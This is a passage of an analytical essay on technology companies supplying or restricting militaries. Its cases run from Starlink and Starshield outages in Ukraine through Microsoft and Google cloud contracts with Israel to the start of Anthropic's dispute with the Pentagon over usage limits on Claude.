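The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* summarises a July 2025 Reuters investigation. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage around Beryslav, a town in the Kherson region where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle a Russian force. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* quotes the engineer as telling colleagues, "We have to do this." According to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report, at least 100 terminals went offline, which interrupted drones and artillery and disrupted the encirclement.

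Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations, according to a Reuters article carried by The Asian Age (2025). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. The claim comes from anonymous sources, but there were several, and soldiers had described sudden outages at the time. The damage was limited, since Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

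If both accounts are right, Musk behaved much worse at Kherson than over Crimea. Any supplier may decline to extend a service, as he did over Crimea, but cutting one off without warning during an operation endangers soldiers who planned around it.

### From gift to government contract

SpaceX donated only part of Ukraine's Starlink equipment and service. According to SpaceX figures that CNN published in October 2022, governments and other donors had paid for all or part of about 85% of the terminals in Ukraine, but for only about 30% of the internet service. SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the rest. *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reports that Musk threatened to stop funding the service and backed down a day later.

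The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023, and Poland pays for a large share of the other terminals. After the Crimea story came out that September, Air Force leaders said they would need assurances before relying on commercial services in combat. One official told Copp (2023) that the Air Force expected to be able to use what it bought "to support combat operations". SpaceX created Starshield, a military version of Starlink that it sells mainly to the US government. Ukraine's forces received access to it through Washington.

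These contracts solved the problem for the Pentagon, which could negotiate the terms of its service, but did much less for Ukraine, which used Starlink but was not the main customer. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk denied this, and the next month he promised that Starlink would "never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy.

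### Shutting out the Russians

Russian troops also used Starlink. SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia, but they got terminals through third countries and registered them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the end of 2025 they were mounting the terminals on drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the lines. A drone with a satellite link is hard to jam, and its pilot can steer it in real time. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* links the use of Starlink on drones to a stronger Russian campaign against Ukrainian supply routes from January 2026.

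Kyiv and SpaceX worked together to restrict the use of Starlink. By 31 January the service had stopped working on anything moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile. On 2 February Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a "whitelist" of verified terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the others.

The blocking of Russian Starlink terminals is the nearest thing to an experiment on Starlink's military value, because Russian forces lost access while Ukrainian forces kept it. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian command suffered and that assaults decreased in some areas (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, 2026). Ukrainian forces then retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

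That is less than 0.2% of the land Russia occupies, and other things changed in the same weeks. For example, Moscow slowed down Telegram, a messaging app its own soldiers relied on. Still, the Russian army struggled without Starlink even though it had never officially had it. This suggests that Ukraine, which relied on Starlink far more, really did depend on it. The episode also showed that SpaceX could tell the two sides' terminals apart and block terminals based on their speed.

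### The speed limits of October 2026

By the summer, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported that Zelensky had asked Trump and other American officials to help win Musk's permission. One elected president was therefore asking another to lobby a businessman over which targets an army could strike. Three sources told The Kyiv Independent that Musk still opposed this use of Starlink (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*).

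On 14 October Ukraine's Starshield terminals stopped working on fast-moving drones. A presidential adviser said Ukraine's forces had received no warning, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions* (2026). The terminals worked again the next day, but only at speeds up to about 160 kilometres an hour. The United States had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, and the two governments had quarrelled openly that week.

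Nobody has accepted responsibility for restricting Ukraine's access to Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) carries a Reuters report attributing the order to the White House. Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave the order, as does CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. A Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026), includes the American defence secretary's denial.

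| Who is speaking | Who they say decided |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military and ultimately the president, since the government owns and controls Starshield |
| Trump | Not Trump, who claimed not to know who did |
| Hegseth | Not Washington; the provider may make such decisions under its terms of service |
| Two US officials and a Western official, to Reuters | Someone in the White House |
| Sources for the Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Musk |
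| Sources for The Telegraph | Musk proposed it to Trump; one source says Trump agreed |
| SpaceX in November, according to Zelensky | Nobody; the trouble was a technical fault |

Several of these accounts are consistent if Musk proposed the limit and somebody in the White House approved it, but that is only a guess. Meduza also reports that SpaceX contacted the White House during the uproar to agree on a joint statement saying they had coordinated, which makes both sides' later statements weaker evidence.

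Full Starshield service returned after ten days. This followed appeals from Zelensky to SpaceX and Trump, according to Hallas (2026) in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*. The speed cap was back within three weeks, Zoria (2026) reports in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. In late November a senior Ukrainian officer said the cap then applied only over Russian-occupied territory and called it a political decision, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

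Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that the cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. A strike drone takes about 38 minutes to fly 200 kilometres at 320 kilometres an hour, but 75 minutes at 160, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down. Myronyshena's sources describe extremely high losses on some missions and say commanders cancelled others.

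The cap also hurt air defence. Russia's ordinary Shahed attack drones cruise at about 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor held to 161 cannot catch one from behind, and the newer jet-powered versions fly much faster. Zelensky said some Russian strikes had succeeded for this reason, according to *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says* (Taradiuk, 2026). The drones' speeds support his claim, though he had reason to stress the harm.

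### Depending on one owner

Armies have long depended on foreign suppliers for spare parts and ammunition. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, explains that a satellite link is different because the network's owner decides every day where and how it works, whereas a tank belongs to the army that bought it. The owner can cut service within minutes in a single district or to users moving above a set speed. Software on a customer's own servers falls in between, since it keeps running after a dispute with the supplier but becomes outdated without updates.

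Musk had an argument for setting limits, because SpaceX's terms forbid using the civilian service for lethal attacks and he accused Ukraine of doing so. A firm may also reasonably not want to guide missiles into a nuclear power's territory. However, Ukraine could have planned around a limit it knew about before signing, but not around one its pilots discovered in flight. The wider dispute over private limits on military use reached a crisis with Anthropic.

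If the White House gave the October order, Ukraine's weakness was its dependence on the United States rather than on one erratic billionaire, and American civilian control worked as designed. There is a precedent from March 2025, when Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and the American company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users' access to satellite images that the US government had been providing. Nationalising SpaceX would not have helped Ukraine in either case.

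The uncertainty about who decided was itself harmful, because Ukraine could not appeal to the right person and American voters and legislators could not hold anyone to account. A contract that named the official who could order a restriction, and required notice to the user, would have fixed much of this without taking away anyone's power to refuse.

None of this shows that Ukraine was wrong to accept Starlink. No other network could have done the same job in 2022, and a link that failed occasionally was far better than none. If SpaceX had refused from the start, Ukraine's replacement would have been much worse, so Starlink is the best example in this debate of a case where a company's refusal would have mattered.

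### Europe looks for other networks

European governments had paid for much of Ukraine's Starlink service but found they had no say in it. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) includes the quotation "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that by December several NATO members wanted alternatives for their own forces.

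Their choices are poor. The only large European network is OneWeb, which the Franco-British company Eutelsat runs with just over 600 satellites. Averre writes that its terminals cost up to $10,000 and even the portable military model weighs about nine kilograms. Germany has been paying for OneWeb in Ukraine, but fewer than 1,000 terminals there used it in spring 2025. The European Union plans a secure network of 348 satellites called IRIS², with the first launches due in 2029. In October 2026, Ukraine tested a first small satellite of its own and signed an agreement with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore another network.

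SpaceX launched Ukraine's satellite and is due to launch OneWeb's next 32. Averre presents this as another dependency. It is a milder one, because SpaceX can delay a rival's launch but cannot switch off a satellite already in orbit.

A second supplier helps only if no single decision can stop both. Suppose an army has a 10% chance of losing each of two networks in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If one government can halt both, the chance stays close to 10%. Buying from a second American company would therefore protect Europe if Musk cut off service, but not if the White House ordered both companies to stop.

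### Palantir and its European critics

European governments have bought Palantir's software despite the same worry. NATO has its own version of Maven. In December 2025, Britain's defence ministry awarded the company a contract worth about £240 million without a competition, and France's domestic intelligence service renewed its contract. France first bought the software after the 2015 terrorist attacks and has been looking for a French replacement since.

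Buyers of Palantir's software say that it already exists, works with allies' systems and would take years to copy. Critics answer that American law can compel an American company to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored in Europe. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that army experts had advised against Palantir partly for that reason. Palantir says that customers control their own data and can run the software on their own machines. This reduces the risk of a sudden shutdown, but it does little to reduce the cost of replacing the software after ten years of building everything around it.

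The European Union has begun to use money to change these habits. Its €150 billion defence loan programme, adopted in May 2025, generally requires at least 65% of the cost of what governments buy to come from parts made in the Union, Ukraine or a few closely linked countries. Such rules can raise prices and slow deliveries during the war. These drawbacks are small for ammunition, where European factories are competitive. For satellite links, independence would currently mean a much worse service, so it is sensible to keep Starlink and pay for a backup as well.

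### Helsing and the Spotify boycott

Helsing, which three founders set up in Munich in 2021 to make military AI, is Europe's best-known attempt at a home-grown supplier. It sells to European governments and has agreed to supply Ukraine with 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones, after an earlier order for 4,000 of a simpler model. The HX-2's onboard software is meant to recognise and follow a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. An army with such drones depends less on anyone's satellites, but only because the drone takes over more of the pilot's tasks. If the pilot has already picked the target, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

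How well Helsing's HX-2 drone works is disputed. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that HX-2s had struggled in front-line trials, with many failing to take off, and that Germany was holding back further orders for Ukraine. Helsing rejected the account. The following month, German legislators approved the first orders for Germany's own army from Helsing and a rival, Stark, worth about €270 million each. Some legislators objected that Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel owns a small stake in Stark, so buying from a German company does not fully remove American influence.

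Helsing's chairman is Daniel Ek, the co-founder of the music service Spotify. In June 2025 Ek's investment company led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, and musicians began to leave Spotify in protest. The American band Deerhoof was the first to leave, saying it did not want its music "killing people". King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Godspeed You! Black Emperor left that summer, and Massive Attack followed in September.

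Helsing answered that its technology was going only to European countries, for deterrence and for defence against Russia in Ukraine. Spotify pointed out that the two companies are separate, but the musicians were objecting to what Ek does with a fortune their work helped create. Like the Google employees who opposed Maven, they can hold that they should not contribute to something they think wrong, even if they don't expect leaving Spotify to stop any drones.

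The boycott has achieved little as a form of pressure. Spotify ended 2025 with 290 million paying subscribers, about 10% more than a year earlier. Ek kept the investment in Helsing, which had already been made and which subscribers could not undo by leaving. He moved from chief executive to executive chairman at the start of 2026, but there is no good evidence that the protest was the cause.

The moral case for the boycott is weaker against Helsing than against many other arms makers. Ukraine needs weapons to resist an invasion, and a musician who opposes all weapons has to explain what Ukrainians should do instead. A musician who objects only to AI weapons has a more reasonable complaint, as does one who doubts that Helsing's customers will always be defending themselves. Helsing promises to work only with democracies, but democracies have also started wars.

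### What a war of self-defence can show

Ukraine is good evidence that commercial technology can help a country resist a stronger invader, and that firms can deliver it much faster than a defence ministry normally buys it. Few critics of military work say that Ukraine should have fought without Starlink, though that follows from the view that technology companies should never supply an army.

Ukraine's defence gives less support to the claim that the largest technology firms in particular must supply the military. Drones probably did the most damage, and they came mostly from new Ukrainian companies and Chinese factories. Starlink was hard to replace, but nobody has shown how much worse the alternatives to Palantir's targeting software would have been.

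The war also provides little evidence about whether this technology deters attack, because most of it arrived after deterrence had failed. If Ukraine had owned two million drones in 2021, Russia might not have invaded, or it might have discounted them as it discounted the rest of Ukraine's army.

Firms use what they learn in Ukraine to improve products they sell elsewhere, and the justice of Ukraine's cause does not justify those other sales. In January 2026, for example, Ukraine opened a collection of battlefield data, built on Palantir's software, that companies can use to train AI to intercept drones. This improves Ukraine's defences, but engineers who joined a firm to help Ukraine may find their work used in a war they oppose. A supplier could try to prevent that by restricting where and how customers use its products. Ukraine's pilots have already lost drones because of such restrictions,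 so the terms would have to be clear before the fighting starts.

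## Microsoft and Google contracts with the US Army and Israel

In October 2018, four months after staff protests led Google to give up Project Maven, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that his company would keep supplying the American armed forces. Microsoft kept to that policy in 2019, when its own employees protested against a US Army contract. But in 2025 it cut off some services to an intelligence unit of Israel's government, which is also elected. Google and Amazon had already signed a contract with Israel that reportedly gave them no right to do the same.

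### Microsoft's argument from democracy

In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), Smith wrote that everyone in the United States depends on the people who serve in its military. He acknowledged that the military's record is not unblemished, but said it has fought just wars, including the ones that ended slavery and freed Western Europe. Because the executive, Congress and the courts control the military, he argued, decisions about AI weapons belong to the country's democratic processes, and a company should try to influence them by arguing for good laws. He thought a firm that stopped selling to the military would lose much of its chance to be heard. The next month he told Versano and Heath (2018) that Microsoft expected to be more persuasive if it stayed engaged.

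This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants a company to overrule the voters. American employees who oppose a war can vote and campaign like other citizens, and there is no obvious reason to give software engineers an extra say. The argument is weaker as a reason to sell, since civilian control does not oblige a company to supply anything. Smith's claim about influence is also doubtful. He promised the technology in advance without conditions, and a customer that knows its supplier will never leave can ignore the supplier's advice.

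The promise covered only the United States. Smith wrote that Microsoft would have to "work through these issues in other countries". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, stated the principle more broadly in February 2019, when he told CNN (2019) that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Taken literally, his statement would commit the company to supplying any elected government's army with anything it makes.

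### A headset for the US Army

Nadella was answering a protest over HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that lays digital images over what the wearer sees. In November 2018 the Army had agreed to pay $479 million for a version for training and combat, with "increased lethality" among its stated aims. In a letter reproduced in full in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, employees called on Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing any weapons technology, and set up an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. The organisers eventually counted more than 250 signatures, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. That was about 0.2% of the staff, compared with nearly 5% at Google the year before.

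The signatories replied that Smith's offer to move objectors to other projects did not help engineers who had already built HoloLens, believing it would help architects, surgeons and people learning the piano. Anyone who works on dual-use technology faces this problem. Microsoft could have told its staff about the Army's interest early enough for objectors to leave the team. Giving every past contributor a veto would not solve the problem, because a general-purpose product has thousands of contributors who disagree with each other.

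Microsoft kept the contract, and in March 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to 120,000 headsets over ten years for as much as $21.9 billion. The Pentagon's testing office reported that most of the soldiers in a 2022 field trial had at least one symptom such as headache, eyestrain or nausea, and that they hit fewer targets, more slowly, with the headsets than with their existing equipment. Testers also complained that the display's glow could give away their position at night. Congress refused the $400 million the Army wanted for its next batch and provided $40 million to improve the design.

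A slimmer version did better in 2023, but Microsoft never mass-produced it. In February 2025 the company announced that Anduril, a defence start-up, would take over the programme, and the Army approved the transfer that spring. Microsoft remained as the cloud provider. The Army has since paid Anduril and a rival, Rivet, to build prototypes of a successor.

The protesters had objected that the headset would help people kill, but the early version made soldiers less effective at killing. Its technical faults did far more than the protesters' letter to end Microsoft's role. They are also evidence against the assumption, shared by Smith and Palantir's executives, that the best commercial technology will be the best military technology. If Microsoft had refused the contract in 2019, the Army would probably have lost little, though Anduril may yet benefit from what Microsoft learned.

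### What Israel's cloud contract allows

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and Israel can extend it. The terms are secret, but in October 2025 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian jointly described them. Their article, which The Wire republished, draws on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract.

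According to these documents, Israel may use any Google or Amazon cloud service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The companies may not restrict its use on other grounds, even if that use violates their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they cut Israel off, they face heavy financial penalties and a lawsuit. According to one document, officials wanted to prevent the companies from deciding that "a certain customer is causing them damage" and ending the service. They were thinking of pressure on the companies from employees and shareholders, and of lawsuits in Europe.

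Another reported term applies if a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then alert Israel by making a payment within 24 hours. The amount is the country's dialling code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). If even that payment would break the order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels, which would reveal the handover but not the country. Israeli officials noted that this term could force the companies to break either the contract or American law.

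Amazon replied that it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and Google said that any suggestion of illegal activity was absurd. Israel's finance ministry said it was baseless to claim that it makes companies break the law, but confirmed that both firms are under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". None of them denied that the clauses exist, and Google declined to say which demands it had accepted. The terms are therefore probably much as reported, but there is no evidence that either company has sent a coded payment.

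Israel had a legitimate reason to want a guarantee of service. A clause like the one in Nimbus would have given Ukraine grounds to object to the Starshield speed limits. But the clause also binds a supplier that discovers a serious abuse.

### Sit-ins and dismissals at Google

Employees of Google and Amazon had campaigned against Nimbus since 2021. The campaign grew after 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped around 250. Israel responded with a war in Gaza that has killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. On 16 April 2024, Google staff occupied part of the company's New York office and the office of its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, in California. Police arrested nine of them that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count.

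Google said it had confirmed that every employee it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, though some said they had only watched or talked to the protesters. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "debate politics". Most employers would dismiss people who take over an executive's office, so the sit-ins gave Google an easy justification that it lacked in 2018, when the Maven protesters mostly signed a letter. The dismissals also made later dissent riskier. וולמן (2026) reported in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* that some of the Google DeepMind members who resigned over military sales in October 2026 said colleagues were afraid to criticise the company in case it hurt their careers.

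Google said that Nimbus was for ordinary government work and was not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence uses. This is hard to reconcile with Israeli accounts. A commander in the army's computing unit credited the cloud companies with giving it "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, and several security sources told +972 that the army uses the Nimbus data centres extensively. Google may have been describing the contract's main purpose, while its employees were asking what Israel could do under it.

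### Unit 8200's recordings

Microsoft lost the Nimbus competition, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon accepted Israel's conditions. It kept selling to the Israeli military under separate contracts with its usual terms of service. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the military's Unit 8200, which does roughly the work of the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

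The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store everyone's. Many of the Palestinians who carried out stabbings and car attacks in 2015 had been teenagers unknown to the security services, so watching suspects had not helped. Sariel met Nadella in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers were soon working with the unit daily on a separate area of Azure. Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

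By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were calls, there would be roughly 36 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. The true figure is lower because dozens of other army units also use Azure, but the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan deadly air strikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an "excuse" in the recordings. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by catching people who were planning attacks. Both accounts are likely to be true, since a record of everyone's conversations helps to find attackers and also to blackmail or detain people who have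 attacked nobody. The unit still failed to foresee the Hamas attack, although its enthusiasm for storing calls from Gaza seems to have grown mostly afterwards.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military said that it follows international law in countering terrorism. It later added that Microsoft did not store or process data for it and never had, but Microsoft's findings contradicted this within two months.

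### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

On 25 September 2025, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft's AI services and its storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company had applied this rule in every country for more than two decades.

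The review did not open any of the customer's files, which Microsoft's privacy rules forbid. The law firm Covington & Burling worked from the company's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look up. An earlier review, which the company announced in May, had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Leaks and press reports therefore provided information that internal checks had not. By then, employees had been disrupting Microsoft's events, and 60 investors with shares worth $80 million, a tiny part of the company, had demanded a review of its oversight.

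Microsoft's restrictions on Unit 8200 had little practical effect. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* noted that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the army from shifting the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied other products to the ministry, some for military purposes.

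According to אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, Microsoft published its final account in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the findings and lists what Israel's defence ministry still buys, including cloud computing and AI translation. The company promises to check national security contracts more closely before signing them, and to review them again when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. Employees can now report concerns anonymously.

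Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This could matter a great deal because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may not be allowed to tell headquarters what a project is for. Some of the engineers on the Azure project had served in Unit 8200.

These procedures are sensible, but Microsoft has not listed the other military uses it would refuse. Some employees think it has done far too little. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned in July 2026, accusing the company of complicity in crimes in Gaza and telling colleagues they had the power and responsibility to act.

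### When a supplier is complicit

To be complicit is to share responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, so a supplier's complicity depends largely on whether Israel did wrong. A United Nations commission of inquiry and many human rights groups have called Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide, which Israel denies. But the case against Microsoft does not depend on whether it was a genocide, because recording a whole population's phone calls breaks the company's own rules whatever the recordings are for. A supplier's share of the responsibility depends mainly on what it knew, how much it contributed and whether it could have stopped supplying.

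Dutch courts considered the first two of these in the case of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who in the 1980s sold Iraq a chemical used in both mustard gas and the textile industry. They convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he knew what Iraq would make from it and his deliveries were important to the weapons programme. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he knew of his customers' genocidal intent. Cloud storage is much further from the killing than an ingredient of poison gas, and no court appears to have convicted a cloud company on similar grounds. But the case shows that a seller who knows a product will be used for war crimes can be convicted even if the product also has civilian uses.

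What Microsoft knew is disputed. The leaked documents apparently do not state the project's ultimate purpose, which supports the company's denial. But they record that Unit 8200 planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". If that is right, some people in the company knew or could easily have guessed, though its leaders may not have known. They had a reason not to ask, since Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

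Amazon's position looks similar. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation from November 2026, which alleges that an Israeli army department put 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians on Amazon's cloud early in the war to use the company's facial recognition software. The army reportedly used the software to look for hostages as well as suspected militants. Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers do on its cloud, and the army declined to comment on its contracts. But leaked documents reportedly show that the department notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024, in which case Amazon did not need to look at any files to learn about it.

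Cloud companies have good reason not to read their customers' files, because hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties use the same services. But Microsoft learned a good deal in its second review from bills and emails alone. A supplier can also ask a military customer what a large project is for before building it, as a bank asks where a large deposit came from, and if it chooses not to ask, it has a much weaker excuse for not knowing.

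The size of Microsoft's contribution is harder to judge. It was large at the time, because Azure allowed the unit to store millions of people's calls instead of tens of thousands. But the unit had alternatives. One source said that buying its own servers would have been significantly cheaper, and the unit planned to move to Amazon as soon as Microsoft withdrew. Refusing in 2021 would therefore probably have delayed the system or made it smaller for a while. The connection to any one air strike is weaker still, because officers had to search the recordings, combine them with other intelligence and decide to attack. The ministry's email and translation software are even less directly connected to the strikes, though anyone who thinks the whole campaign is criminal will object to them too.

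Microsoft stopped within two months of the story. Google and Amazon could also stop, even if their contract forbids it, by withdrawing and paying the penalties, which they can afford. The contract would be a poor excuse for continuing, because they chose to sign it, and Google at least knew what it was agreeing to. According to The Intercept, one of Google's lawyers warned beforehand that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

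A better contract would let the supplier suspend service for a short list of abuses, after giving notice and letting an independent arbitrator hear both sides. Notice protects soldiers who depend on the service during an operation, but it also gives a surveillance unit time to copy its data and carry on elsewhere, as Unit 8200 seems to have done without any formal notice.

### Whether a democratic customer is enough

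Israel holds competitive elections and has independent courts and a free press. After the Hamas attack, it had a right to defend its people. Under Nadella's 2019 principle, this would be enough to justify supplying its army. Smith reasoned differently in the 2025 announcement: "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company." He added that, like any company, Microsoft decides what to offer its customers. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Nadella meant only the institutions that Americans elect.

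The best reason for trusting a democratic customer is that its institutions can correct its mistakes. In this case they did so only partly. Israeli journalists and intelligence officers helped expose the recordings. But when justice ministry lawyers examined the move to foreign servers in 2022, they worried that courts abroad might restrict the service. Berger, a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, argues that judges in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and that Unit 8200 had strong incentives to watch more people after its failure in October 2023. Berger therefore thinks outside pressure from technology companies can be valuable.

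Elections offer even less protection here, because the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections. They are not Israeli citizens, although Israel controls much of their lives. For a battle with another state's army, defenders of the sales can fairly reply that no army's foreign enemies get a vote and that the laws of war exist to protect them instead. That reply is much less convincing for the West Bank, where Israel has ruled a civilian population since 1967. In 2024 the International Court of Justice found that Israel's presence in the occupied territories was unlawful, in an advisory opinion that Israel rejects.

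Technology firms have good reason to help a democracy defend itself, but whether to sell it a particular product also depends on how the product will be used and on whom. Microsoft can reasonably protect Israeli hospitals from hackers while refusing to store the phone calls of every Palestinian. These considerations apply equally to sales to the United States, whose wars also affect people who cannot vote in its elections.

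Another objection is that nobody elected Microsoft either. Berger points out that the company's line is unclear, because if it objects to the surveillance itself, it is hard to see why the unit should keep Word and Excel. Berger suggests that companies publish their limits in advance and that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions. Governments may also respond by depending less on foreign suppliers. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres. A supplier could not use its terms of service to cut off an army that owns its servers, whether that army is resisting an invasion or recording a population's phone calls.

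## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly stops the two companies from limiting how the army uses their cloud services. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for much the same freedom. Anthropic already sold its Claude models to the American military and wanted to continue, but it refused to drop two limits on their use. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security.

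Anthropic and the Pentagon both have an interest in how people remember their dispute, so the best record is the emails and sworn statements they gave to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin summarises these in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side disputes most of the facts in the order.

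### How the military came to use Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. An appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) links this use to "various military operations". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

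Since March 2025 most of this work has run on Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that has fewer safeguards than the commercial one.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training that shapes what the model will do | Yes | Yes, with fewer refusals |
| Software that watches for harmful use | Can step in as it happens | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot step in |
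| Usage policy | Full list of banned uses | Shorter list; allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |

The military's usage policy always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but these bans were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

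In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Pentagon's staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but not the two bans.

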